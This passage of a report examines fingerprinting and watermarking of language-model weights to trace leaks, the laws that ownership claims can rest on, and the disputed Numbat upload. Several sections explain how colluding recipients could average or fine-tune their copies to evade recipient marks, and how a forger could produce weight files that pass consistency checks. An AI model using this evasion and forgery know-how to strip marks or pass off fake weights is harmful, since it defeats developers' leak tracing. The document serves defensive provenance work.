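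Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, found codewords whose length is roughly the square root of Boneh and Shaw's, and proved that nobody can shorten them by more than a constant factor. His codewords are random. For each position, the distributor picks a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each customer a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise.

After a leak, the distributor compares every customer's codeword with the one in the leaked copy and scores the matches, giving rare ones the most weight. Under the scoring rule in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011), if each customer had a 10% chance of getting a 1 at some position and the leaked copy has a 1 there, a customer with a 1 gains 3 points and a customer with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent customer's score averages zero however the colluders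 mix their copies, because they don't know that customer's codeword. The colluders' combined score grows with the length of the code.

If n is the number of copies, c the largest number of colluders and ε the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent, Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a code of this length is enough:

length = 23.79·c²·ln(n/ε)

Tardos's original proof required a constant of 100 instead of 23.79, and for very large coalitions the constant falls to about 4.93. With 20 customers, three colluders and a 1% risk of a false accusation, the code needs about 1,630 positions. Planning for six colluders quadruples that to about 6,500, while having 10,000 customers and still three colluders raises it only to about 2,960. At a million marked weights per position, 1,630 positions would take up about 2% of a model with 70 billion weights.

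This is far more than the nine million weights that were enough for three colluders in the earlier example, but the guarantee covers any way of choosing symbols where the colluders' copies differ, not just averaging.

The guarantee holds only if at most c people collude, and it covers identifying only one of them. Tardos's code also requires the distributor to read every symbol, which is a serious drawback for models, since pruning and heavy fine-tuning can erase marks. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* describes codes that tolerate erasures, but they are much longer in practice.

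Laarhoven and de Weger point out that a "user" in these proofs is one marked copy, so a person with three copies counts as three colluders. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) notes that someone could get several copies by posing as several participants. If a developer checks customers' identities carelessly, one person may therefore be able to act as several colluders.

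### Triggers divided among customers

If someone runs a leaked copy behind an online service, the developer has to identify it from its answers. Giving each customer a unique set of triggers works against a single leaker, but three colluders could run their copies side by side and suppress any answer that only one copy gives.

Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each trigger to a random selection of copies. In their experiments with 2,048 copies, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given trigger. Three copies then share about 1.4% of the triggers, or 29 out of 2,048. All three give the registered answer to those 29, so the colluders see no disagreement and have no reason to intervene. An innocent customer's copy would have only about seven of the 29.

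The developer counts how many of each customer's triggers work and names the customer with the highest count. With more than 2,048 triggers in total, or about 500 in each copy, this method correctly named one of three colluders almost every time. It worked whether the colluders gave the majority answer, gave the minority answer or refused to reply when their copies disagreed.

Larger coalitions could be a problem. The number of triggers that Nasery and colleagues can prove to be sufficient for K colluders grows in proportion to 2^K·K^(K+1). Going from three colluders to six multiplies that number by more than 27,000, while the length of Tardos's code grows only fourfold. Nasery and colleagues expect coalitions to stay small because running K copies for every prompt takes K times as much compute. But colluders who average their weights have only one model to run. The paper also leaves open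 what happens when colluders fine-tune their copies as well.

### Making a new mark cheaply

Training a separate set of triggers into every copy takes more computation as the number of customers grows. *Fingerprint Vector* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a mark into a base model once, subtracts the original weights, and adds the difference, or vector, to other models derived from the same base. On eight derivatives of Llama 2, between 62.5% and 100% of the triggers from *Instructional Fingerprinting* worked after the transfer. All eight received the same mark, so the test could show ownership but not whose copy it was. A developer could adapt the method by training one vector per customer and adding it to each new version of the model. Ten versions for 20 customers would then take 20 training runs instead of 200, if the versions stay close enough to the original for the vectors to work.

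*EmbTracker* (2026) trains even less, only one row of the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. It gives each recipient a different trigger by putting that row in a different place in each copy's table. The developer tests a leaked copy with each recipient's trigger in turn. But if the copies are otherwise identical, two recipients who compare theirs can see which rows differ.

In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (May 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues avoid a separate training run for each customer by training a second network, called a generator, to turn a written description of a mark into an adapter. Each description contains a trigger and the answer the trigger should produce, such as a customer's ID. They trained the generator on 1,988 descriptions, adjusting it according to how well the language model gave the described answer with the adapter attached. This took 25 to 120 hours on one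 graphics processor, depending on the size of the language model. The developer can then create each new mark with a single pass through the generator and merge the resulting adapter into the customer's copy.

Chen and colleagues tried 300 new descriptions on each of 15 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and reported success rates of 96% to 100%. These figures are weaker evidence for tracing than they seem. For each mark, they collected 100 answers with the trigger and 100 without it, and counted a success if the two sets differed in their similarity to the registered answer with a p-value below 0.05. The model did not have to give the exact answer, and they did not check whether a copy responds only to its own trigger. A developer who used the same criterion to search among 20 customers could expect about one innocent customer to match by chance per investigation. Looking for the exact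 ID in the answer would be much stricter. Chen and colleagues did not test collusion.

The marks also lowered scores on a general knowledge test for 14 of the 15 models, by up to 5.5 points, although gains in reading comprehension raised the overall average for most of them.

### Combining cheap marks with codewords

In November 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* introduced PPMoE, a method that uses randomised codewords like Tardos's. It is designed for models whose router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. In the standard version, a codeword has 16 positions, each with four possible symbols. The developer trains 64 adapters once, one for every symbol in every position, and merges 16 of them into each customer's copy. Each position has a secret trigger, and the customer's symbol in that position determines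 which expert the router picks when the trigger appears.

With access to the weights, the developer could identify every copy, even among 10,000 customers. From the text of the answers alone, the method recovered 234 of 240 complete codewords, using 128 queries for each copy. The marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average, but one model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 67.4% to 62.7%.

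If colluders average their copies, the resulting model still contains their adapters at reduced strength. The developer can read off what share of the coalition had each symbol, then look for a group of customers whose symbols match those shares. The table gives the largest coalition from which the developer could name at least one member in every trial.

| Codeword | Adapters trained | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
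|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 32 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 64 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 128 | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 192 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

The two entries of 100 in the first column of results are trivial, because a coalition of all 100 customers leaves nobody innocent to accuse. The other results look surprisingly good compared with the theory. By Laarhoven and de Weger's formula, catching one of five colluders among 10,000 customers at a 1% risk takes about 8,200 positions, while PPMoE did it with 16, mainly because averaging preserves the exact share of each symbol, which gives the developer a lot of information. Colluders who took some layers from one copy and some from another would leave different evidence. *BlackCATT* (2026), which marks models that several data owners train together, tested this kind of mixing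 and found that its marks mostly survived. In its tests, ordinary recipient marks identified a single leaker about as well as BlackCATT's marks did, but failed against coalitions.

### A copy is not a person

Even a perfect match shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. The customer who received that copy may have published it, but an employee could also have done so without permission, or an intruder could have taken it from the customer's servers.

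The leak could also have come from the developer. It must keep the original weights and the secret vectors to test for marks, so it can recreate any customer's copy. A dishonest employee could then leak a copy marked for a customer. Delivery records and access logs can make this unlikely, but the mark cannot rule it out.

Recipient marks are no use for models that anyone can download, because there is no list of recipients. A developer could generate a different copy for every download, but people could register under false names, or download several copies and average them. The marks are more practical when a developer approves each recipient, as Meta did with LLaMA. A mark in the weights would also have been much harder to remove than the download link in LLaMA's files.

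Miqu would have suited recipient marks even better, because Mistral had given the model to only a few customers. Mistral has never described its watermark, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose there were 20 customers, each had a copy marked with its own vector, and the marks were strong enough to survive quantisation. Mistral could have downloaded the leaked files, subtracted its own weights and calculated a score for each customer's vector. One score near 10, with the rest close to zero, would have identified the customer whose copy leaked.

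The vector would not have identified the employee, because everyone with access at that company would have had the same copy. Derivatives such as MiquMaid would probably have contained the same vector, which would still have pointed to the customer rather than to the hobbyists who made them.

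## What legal claims can proof of ownership support?

Researchers use "proof of ownership" to mean evidence that one model's weights came from another's. Whether anyone can legally own weights is a separate question, which courts have barely begun to answer. If Mistral had traced the leaked Miqu files to one customer, for example, it would have known whose copy leaked, but to win a lawsuit it would also have needed a legal right that somebody had violated.

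Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that as of mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights. American developers therefore rely mainly on trade secret law and contracts. In China, a developer has won a case under unfair competition law.

### Do weights have an author?

To win a US copyright case, a developer must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression. Technical evidence, such as a match between the two models' hidden units, can help prove copying, but it is irrelevant to whether the copyright exists.

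Copyright requires a human author. A US appeals court confirmed this in Thaler v. Perlmutter, a case about a picture that the claimant said a machine had made on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to *AI Generated Works Copyright* on Garrett Ham's blog.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights probably lack the human authorship that copyright requires. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but the training process sets the billions of individual weights. The US Copyright Office has compared people who prompt an image generator to clients who instruct a commissioned artist, and such a client is not the author. Henderson and Lemley think developers have about as little control over individual weights as those clients have over the picture, or even less.

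The best argument that copyright does protect weights is an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write in a readable language, and a program called a compiler translates their text into ones and zeros. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), a US appeals court held that copying the ones and zeros infringes copyright even though people can't read them. Weights are also unreadable numbers that a machine produces after people have made the important decisions. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates text a person wrote, but weights aren't a translation of anything a person wrote. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) suggests that high-level control of the training process might still be enough for authorship, but accepts that this is debatable because developers often can't predict or interpret what training produces.

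Copyright also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. Each weight is an instruction to a computer to multiply by a particular value, and that instruction can only be expressed as a number. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, this objection is harder to overcome than the one about authorship.

Under current US law, those who doubt that copyright covers model weights probably have the better case. Copyright protects choices that a person made for expressive reasons, and weights set by training or a random key don't reflect such choices. Embedded marks give developers a partial answer, because they show that a model's function does not dictate its exact weights. Uchida and colleagues could hide a message in a network's weights without harming the network.

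The U.S. Copyright Office has not settled whether developers can hold copyright in model weights. In January 2025, the Office announced in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright covers AI outputs only where a person has determined enough of the expression, and that providing prompts is not enough. That report covers model outputs, not the models themselves. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the Office observes that developers tend to treat weights as proprietary, but it does not decide the copyright question.

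Part 3 identifies a different risk for people who copy weights. If a model has memorised parts of works in its training data, its weights may contain copies of those works, and anyone who copies the weights could infringe the rights of the works' owners. A person who shares a leaked model might infringe a novelist's copyright without infringing the developer's. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that the US statute does not specify whether weights count as a copy. For weights to count, people would at least have to be able to perceive or reproduce the work reliably from them.

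Henderson and Lemley consider whether a developer could exploit this by writing a text, making the model memorise it, and claiming copyright in the copy inside the weights. A trigger could do this if its registered answer were an original poem instead of a single word such as "hedgehog". Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers will try it, because authors suing AI companies already argue that models contain copies of their books. A copier could also remove the poem with further training and keep the rest of the model.

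Other files in the model's folder are easier to protect. People write most software, so copyright usually covers it. Claims about copied code, which came up in both the NovelAI and Llama3-V cases, do not depend on the legal status of the weights. However, as Henderson and Lemley note, people can usually run the same weights with different software, so winning such a case might not stop anyone from using the model.

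The EU's separate right for people who invest substantially in a database may offer another route, since it does not require authorship. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights could qualify as a collection of independently retrievable numbers. One serious objection is that the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that the investment must go into obtaining existing material, not creating it, and training creates the weights. Another is that a single weight means nothing apart from the others. Only makers based in the EU can claim the right, so Mistral could at least have tried it over Miqu. The United States has no equivalent.

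### Takedown notices and missing credits

A takedown notice can succeed without anyone resolving these questions. The DMCA protects hosting sites from paying damages for what their users upload if they remove material promptly after a valid notice and meet some other conditions. The sender must identify the work and the copy and make the same declarations that Meta made to GitHub over LLaMA, but does not need to supply a copyright registration or technical evidence. A cautious host has little reason to examine the claim, because it could lose its protection by keeping the files and loses almost nothing by removing them.

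The uploader can object with a counter-notice. To keep its protection, the host then has to restore the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender of the original notice sues. According to Chambers, US works generally need a registered copyright before their owner can sue, and the Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. An objection could therefore lead to the court ruling that developers have so far avoided. But a counter-notice must include the uploader's name, address and consent to a court's jurisdiction, which would deter most people who post leaked files.

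Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a takedown notice can be liable for the harm it causes. A test with a known false positive rate helps a developer show that it acted in good faith, particularly when the suspected copy has a different name. But the law doesn't require such a test, and an honest mistake could get an innocent company's model removed for two weeks or more.

Relabelling may also violate section 1202 of the US Copyright Act, which protects "copyright management information". This is information that accompanies copies of a work, including its title, the names of its author and owner, the terms for using it, and identifying numbers or symbols that refer to any of these. The section forbids intentionally removing this information, or distributing copies knowing that someone has removed it. Either act is a violation only if the person also knows, or has reason to know,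 that it will help or conceal an infringement. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation.

A licence file or a line naming the developer, such as the DeepSeek MIT notice that Rakuten allegedly removed, fits this definition well. Embedded marks are harder to classify. A lawyer could call a trigger that makes a model answer with the developer's name, or a recipient mark that encodes a customer number, an identifying symbol. The opposing lawyer would reply that the statute refers to information "conveyed in connection with copies", and that a secret mark conveys nothing to people without the key. No court is known to have decided the point.

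Keeping the mark secret also makes intent harder to prove. Someone who doesn't know a mark exists and weakens it by fine-tuning the model on legal documents has not removed it intentionally. To show intent, a developer would need other evidence, such as messages about finding the triggers or a training set designed to suppress them. Some US district courts have also rejected section 1202 claims when the copy was not identical to the original, and that rule would bar claims over most derivatives.

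All these claims require an infringement that removing the mark would help or conceal. If copyright does not cover the weights, copying them is not an infringement, so removing a mark from them cannot help or conceal one. The developer would then have to base its claim on the code or documentation in the same folder.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law does not require an author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and similar state laws, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights that a developer keeps on its own servers can easily meet the first condition.

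Which measures are reasonable depends on the circumstances. Chambers lists technical controls such as encryption, tiered access and monitoring for unauthorised extraction. It also lists administrative controls, such as restricted repositories and procedures for departing employees, and confidentiality terms in contracts. A recipient mark would support a claim that the developer monitored its copies, but it could not replace access controls. If Mistral had sued over the Miqu leak, the leaker's lawyers would have used Arthur Mensch's remark that the company had distributed the model "quite openly" against it. Meta had a better record with LLaMA because it made researchers apply for access and accept a licence.

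The owner then has to prove that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, such as theft, or disclosed or used it in breach of a duty. Recipient marks are useful because they connect a leaked copy to a customer who had promised to keep it confidential. If a company secretly runs leaked weights behind its own service, a fingerprint can show that it has them, but the owner must also show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the weights came from a breach. An unusual download, an internal message or a former employee might provide that evidence.

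Publication weakens a trade secret claim against everyone except the leaker and those who used the secret before it was published. In 2004 a California appeals court reversed an injunction against Andrew Bunner, who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. So many people had already copied it from the internet that it was probably no longer secret when the lower court issued the injunction. LLaMA spread at least as quickly. Meta could still have sued the person who started the torrent, but a hobbyist who downloaded the model a month later could have argued that it was no longer secret.

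Trade secret law does not prevent independent development or reverse engineering either. It does not protect weights that a developer has published, so Moonshot could not have used it against Cursor.

Computer crime law has a similar gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who break into a computer system. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in Van Buren v. United States that someone with permission to access information does not violate the act just by misusing it. An outsider who broke into Anlatan's servers would probably have violated the act, but an approved researcher who shared LLaMA probably did not, even though sharing it broke the licence.

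### Contracts and licences

One way a licence can work is through copyright. It gives people permission to do things that would otherwise infringe, and anyone who ignores its conditions loses that permission. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court held that an open-source software licence could be enforced this way. The user doesn't have to have agreed to anything, because copyright binds everybody. But if copyright does not cover weights, people do not need permission to copy them, and the licence's conditions cannot be enforced through copyright.

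Most openly released models are exposed to this problem. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 leading models have permissive open-source licences, including 223 with Apache 2.0 and 63 with MIT. These are essentially copyright licences, so a developer who complains about a missing MIT notice has a much stronger claim if the other company copied code as well as weights.

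A licence that works as a contract can restrict what people do with material that nobody owns, but it binds only those who agreed to it. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official page. Someone who gets the same files from another user's page or a torrent may never have seen the terms. Mistral presumably had a contract with the customer whose employee leaked Miqu, and could have sued that customer for breaking it. But the people who downloaded the files from "Miqu Dev" had no contract with Mistral, and neither did the makers of the many Miqu derivatives.

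A fingerprint shows where weights came from, but not what their user agreed to. With a recipient mark, the developer can also match a leaked copy to a signed agreement. If a company downloaded a publicly available model from its official page, account records may show that an employee clicked "accept".

US courts sometimes refuse to enforce a valid contract when it would recreate rights that federal copyright law withholds. Lawyers call this preemption, and the courts disagree about how far it goes. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg, a Chicago-based appeals court decided in 1996 that an agreement between two parties differs from copyright and is therefore enforceable. The New York-based appeals court took a stricter view in 2022. The website Genius had transcribed song lyrics that it did not own, and accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of Genius's terms of service. The court rejected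 the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

Henderson and Lemley think that this reasoning threatens many model licences. Bans on commercial use and rules about naming derivatives restrict the copying and adaptation of something the developer may not own. Promises to pay and some bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive. In X Corp. v. Bright Data, a 2024 case about copying public posts from X, a California judge rejected terms that X had imposed on hundreds of millions of users, but distinguished them from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. Moonshot's demand that larger companies sign a separate agreement for Kimi K3 may therefore be easier to enforce than the display clause in its K2.5 licence.

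When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, no developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its model terms. They suspect developers are reluctant to sue partly because developers copy training data from websites whose terms forbid it. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce such terms strictly, those websites could use the ruling against it.

### Douyin's case against Yiruike

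The Beijing Intellectual Property Court avoided most of these difficulties by asking whether one company had competed unfairly with another. China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* describes the case. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had a feature that turned users' photos and videos into cartoon-style images in real time. The company had trained the feature's model on artists' hand-drawn characters paired with real-life images, repeatedly adjusting the design and the weights. Yiruike later added a similar feature to its camera app, B612. Douyin sued for damages and an injunction, alleging that Yiruike had copied the model's structure and weights.

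A comparison showed that the two models were nearly identical in structure and in the data of their convolutional layers, which apply small filters to an image. Yiruike submitted no evidence of a substantial difference. The court concluded that Yiruike had directly used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model without permission.

On 31 March 2025 the court upheld the lower court's judgment for Douyin, relying on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on dishonest business conduct. It did not find copyright infringement, according to the OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026). The court reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained an innovative advantage, income and market benefits from it. The court found that these amounted to a competitive interest that the law protects, and that Yiruike had harmed that interest by violating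 accepted business ethics.

The case shows how useful a comparison of weights can be when the law does not require an author. The evidence was closer to a white-box fingerprint than to a trigger. The court also treated Yiruike's silence as significant. An accused company that trained its own model can produce training records, as Upstage did in the Solar Open dispute.

The ruling protects Douyin's investment against a competitor, so it would help less against a hobbyist who shares leaked weights for free. It also offers little guidance on licence disputes such as the one over Composer 2, where the original model's developer had invited others to build on it. Chinese courts have used similar reasoning for other costly assets. Mondaq's *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* describes a case in which an online shopping platform won against a company that scraped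 its product data.

An American developer would find it harder to use Douyin's strategy. Henderson and Lemley report that US courts have already rejected unfair competition claims in generative AI cases because the claims were really about copying. They expect courts to do the same even if copyright does not cover the copied material.

### Technical evidence in court

A lawsuit can give a developer access to evidence that it could not get on its own. Parties to US civil cases have to hand over relevant material before trial, which according to Chambers can include weights, training records and logs. They must also preserve this material, and a court can penalise a company that destroys it. A developer might therefore sue based on the answers a suspected model gives through an online service, then run a more reliable test on the weights once it obtains them.

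Courts can also proceed when a party refuses to cooperate. When the software company Meishe accused Douyin's owner, ByteDance, of copying its video-editing code, ByteDance would not submit its source code. OFweek reports that the court instead compared Meishe's code with a decompiled version of ByteDance's, which experts reconstruct from the finished program, and found the two substantially similar. Meishe could also point to a former employee who had moved to ByteDance and worked on the relevant part of its app.

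US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear a new kind of expert evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party presenting it has to show that it is more likely than not that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts. Following the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow, judges consider whether:

- others can test the method, and have done so;
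- experts have reviewed and published it;
- it has a known error rate;
- standards control how people use it;
- specialists in the field generally accept it.

By these criteria, Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test would probably do well, because an opposing expert can check the mathematics behind its false positive rate. REEF would do badly at its original threshold because it raises false alarms. A secret trigger would be much easier to defend with a dated commitment and independent tests on unrelated models.

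Even a reliable test needs careful explanation. The false positive rate is the chance that an unrelated model would fail the test, not the chance that a model which failed it is unrelated. Suppose that a test finds 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 3% of other models, roughly what Yang and colleagues reported for most of their source models. A positive result changes the odds as follows:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (0.90 / 0.03)

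A positive test result multiplies the odds of copying by 30. If other evidence already makes copying as likely as not, the probability rises to about 97%. But if the developer picked the suspect from 1,000 equally plausible models, one of which is a copy, the probability rises to only about 3%. In most civil cases the claimant has to show that its version of events is more likely than not, so it needs other evidence that puts the probability of copying above about 3% before the test.

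A Munich court has accepted simple black-box evidence in a related kind of dispute. In a case against the song-generating service Suno, the music rights society GEMA entered the lyrics of protected songs as prompts, without access to the model's weights. The court accepted the outputs as evidence that the model had memorised the songs. Proving that one model descends from another is harder, because unrelated models often give similar answers.

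A developer who shows a trigger to the other side also risks being unable to use it again. US judges can limit disclosure to outside lawyers and experts, and can keep the trigger out of public records. This protects it better than a public demonstration does, but the developer still has to trust the people who see it.

### Reporting stolen weights

Developers may also have duties when someone takes their weights. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, the law's heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10^26 operations.

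Unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, counts as a reportable incident under California's frontier AI law only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

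New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Under an earlier version, unauthorised access to weights could count as a safety incident if it suggested a risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, which brought the act closer to California's law. Such access now counts only if it results in death or injury, according to Wikiwand's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

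Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if the danger is imminent. Hochul said the 72 hours should start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Private individuals cannot sue under the New York act, as IRMI notes. Both state laws may face federal pressure, as the Trump administration favours a single federal law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

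The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats the loss of weights as serious in itself. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to secure them and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

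None of these rules would clearly have applied to Miqu. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Mistral would have had to add more than ten times as much training to reach the European threshold and more than a hundred times as much to reach California's.

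For larger models, tests of origin could affect when these deadlines begin. A developer that matches anonymous files online to its private weights can no longer say it is unaware of a leak. If the EU code covers the developer, it would then have five days to report a serious breach. In California and New York, it would also have to find out whether anyone had died or been injured as a result.

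## What can proof of ownership change once copies are public?

A developer who can prove that a public copy contains its weights usually still needs somebody else to act on the proof.

| Use of the proof | Access the test needs | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming or denying a leak | The leaked files and the developer's own weights | Nobody, but the public has to trust the developer or a neutral examiner |
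| Finding services that run the model | The service's answers | Nobody for the test; the service, its hosting company or a court for a remedy |
| Getting a platform to remove copies | None if the uploader names the source; otherwise the files, which the platform holds | The platform |
| Gaining credit or payment | Public clues or answers at first; the weights if the firm denies copying | The firm or a court |
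| Deterring recipients | None beforehand; the leaked weights or a service's answers afterwards | The recipients, who must know about the marks and fear the consequences |

### The Numbat upload

By 1 November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user had uploaded what looked like the largest leak yet. According to burner22, in *numbat*, the files were an unfinished version of Anthropic's next top model, with about 14 trillion weights in 114 layers. The upload was split into 772 parts totalling 7.72 TB. The uploader would not say how they got the files and invited people to make more copies. Hugging Face listed 5,846 downloads in the previous month.

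The name was genuine. In March, Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, and *Inside Claude Code* reported that the code mentioned an unreleased model called Numbat. burner22 quoted the line, a programmer's reminder to remove something "when we launch numbat". But anyone could have read it in the seven months before the upload, so knowing the name did not require inside access.

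Hugging Face displayed a size of 6.8 trillion parameters, about half of what burner22 claimed. That looks suspicious, but the storage format can explain it. burner22 said the weights were in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chip company NVIDIA. In this format, as Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, explain, every 16 values share an 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit to each. The files therefore have room for

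7.72 × 10^12 bytes × 8 / 4.5 ≈ 13.7 × 10^12 weights

Software usually packs two 4-bit values into one byte (ruixiang63, 2026, *NVFP4 Scales, Quantization, and Intuition*). If the site counts each byte as one parameter, 13.7 trillion weights appear as about 6.9 trillion, or slightly fewer if some are stored at 16 bits. The same happens to models of undisputed origin. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, but Hugging Face lists NVIDIA's 4-bit version, *DeepSeek-R1-0528-FP4*, at 397 billion.

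This calculation leaves out the scales. If the site counts them, a complete upload would have shown about 7.7 trillion, and the lower figure would mean that some shards were missing. That would fit burner22's statement that shards were still uploading. Either way, the mismatch does not show that the files were fake.

Their size does not show that they were real, either. *leviathan-19t*, another upload on Hugging Face, has 19 trillion weights, all of them zero. Its maker explains that the site takes the parameter count from the headers, which describe the tables in each file, and never reads the tables. The files officially take up 9.5 TB, but the maker sent only a few hundred kilobytes, because the site's storage system recognises identical blocks and transfers them once. An earlier all-zero model, *vacuum-16t*, had more parameters than any real model on the site.

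Random numbers would not shrink like this, but someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could upload 7.72 TB of them in about 17 hours, or save time by reusing the same shard.

### Why consistent files prove nothing about origin

burner22 argued that the files must be genuine because they agreed with one another. The index matched the shards, the supplied program had a place for every table, and each group of 4-bit values fitted its scale.

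A forger could achieve all of this without any model. They would fill the tables with random numbers, run an ordinary quantisation program on them, and generate the index from the result. The quantisation program would make the scales fit the values automatically. Genuine files would pass the same checks, so passing multiplies the odds that the files are genuine by

(chance that genuine files pass) / (chance that forged files pass) ≈ 1/1

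and leaves them where they were. burner22 also pointed out that the design was what people would expect of Anthropic's next model, but a forger can read the same predictions as everyone else.

A useful check compares the files with something the uploader did not make. Outsiders could do some of this with a single shard of about 10 GB. The singular values that He and colleagues used for their fingerprint follow a known curve in a table of random numbers, and training pulls some of them away from it. If the weights looked trained, outsiders could then compare them with DeepSeek, Kimi and other open models, since a forger could have filled the tables with another model's weights. Files that passed both checks would contain a trained model of unknown origin, and only Anthropic, or someone with inside evidence, could connect it to Anthropic.

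Miqu's users could try the model themselves, but Numbat would need about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips just to hold the weights, by burner22's estimate. That estimate is a little odd, because NVFP4 gets its speed from NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, as Huang and colleagues explain, and Amazon's chips would have to convert the numbers first. Anthropic might still have used the format to save memory, so this is only a reason for doubt.

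The upload was probably fake. Copying 7.72 TB out of Anthropic unnoticed would be difficult, and an outsider could have invented everything burner22 presented. However, nobody has publicly settled the question, and Anthropic has made no known comment on it.

### What a developer gives away by answering

Anthropic could quickly check whether the weights were its own. burner22 said the files came from step 1,830,000 of the training run. If Anthropic had a checkpoint from that step, it could quantise the checkpoint in the same way and compare blocks of values with those in the files. A block of sixteen 4-bit values has 16^16 possible combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Some values are more common than others in real weights, so one matching block would not be conclusive, but a few hundred would be. If the uploader had altered the weights, Anthropic could use the tests for fine-tuned copies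 instead.

Convincing other people is harder, especially when the developer is denying a match. A developer that wants to prove a match can reveal a dated hash or let a neutral examiner see both sets of weights. To prove that no match exists, it would have to give the examiner every large model it has trained and some assurance that the list is complete, so in practice the public has to take a denial on trust.

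Confirming a leak can also harm the developer. Competitors would learn that the number of layers, the design and the training log in the upload were accurate, and everyone else would learn that the files were worth keeping. Mistral could confirm the Miqu leak with little harm to itself because the model was old, but a developer with an unfinished flagship model has much more to lose.

The first time a developer denies a fake leak without giving details, it reveals little. But if it denies every fake, people will take its first "no comment" as confirmation that a leak is real. The developer can avoid this by refusing to comment on any alleged leak, though it then leaves false stories uncorrected.

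Anthropic responded promptly to the Claude Code leak, which exposed source code but no weights. It told Fortune (2026) that a release had included "some internal source code" and blamed human error in packaging. It had little choice, since the code came from its own official download and nobody doubted it was genuine.

Denying a fake leak can also protect people from malware. burner22's instructions included an option that lets a downloaded model run its uploader's code, and a famous name can attract downloads. *Hugging Face malware supply chain* (2026), a short news item, reports that a password-stealing program disguised as a privacy tool reached 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours before Hugging Face removed it. Nobody has reported malware in the Numbat files. Still, a developer that knows a supposed leak is fake and sees people running code from it has a good reason to break a no-comment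 policy.

### Finding the services that run a copy

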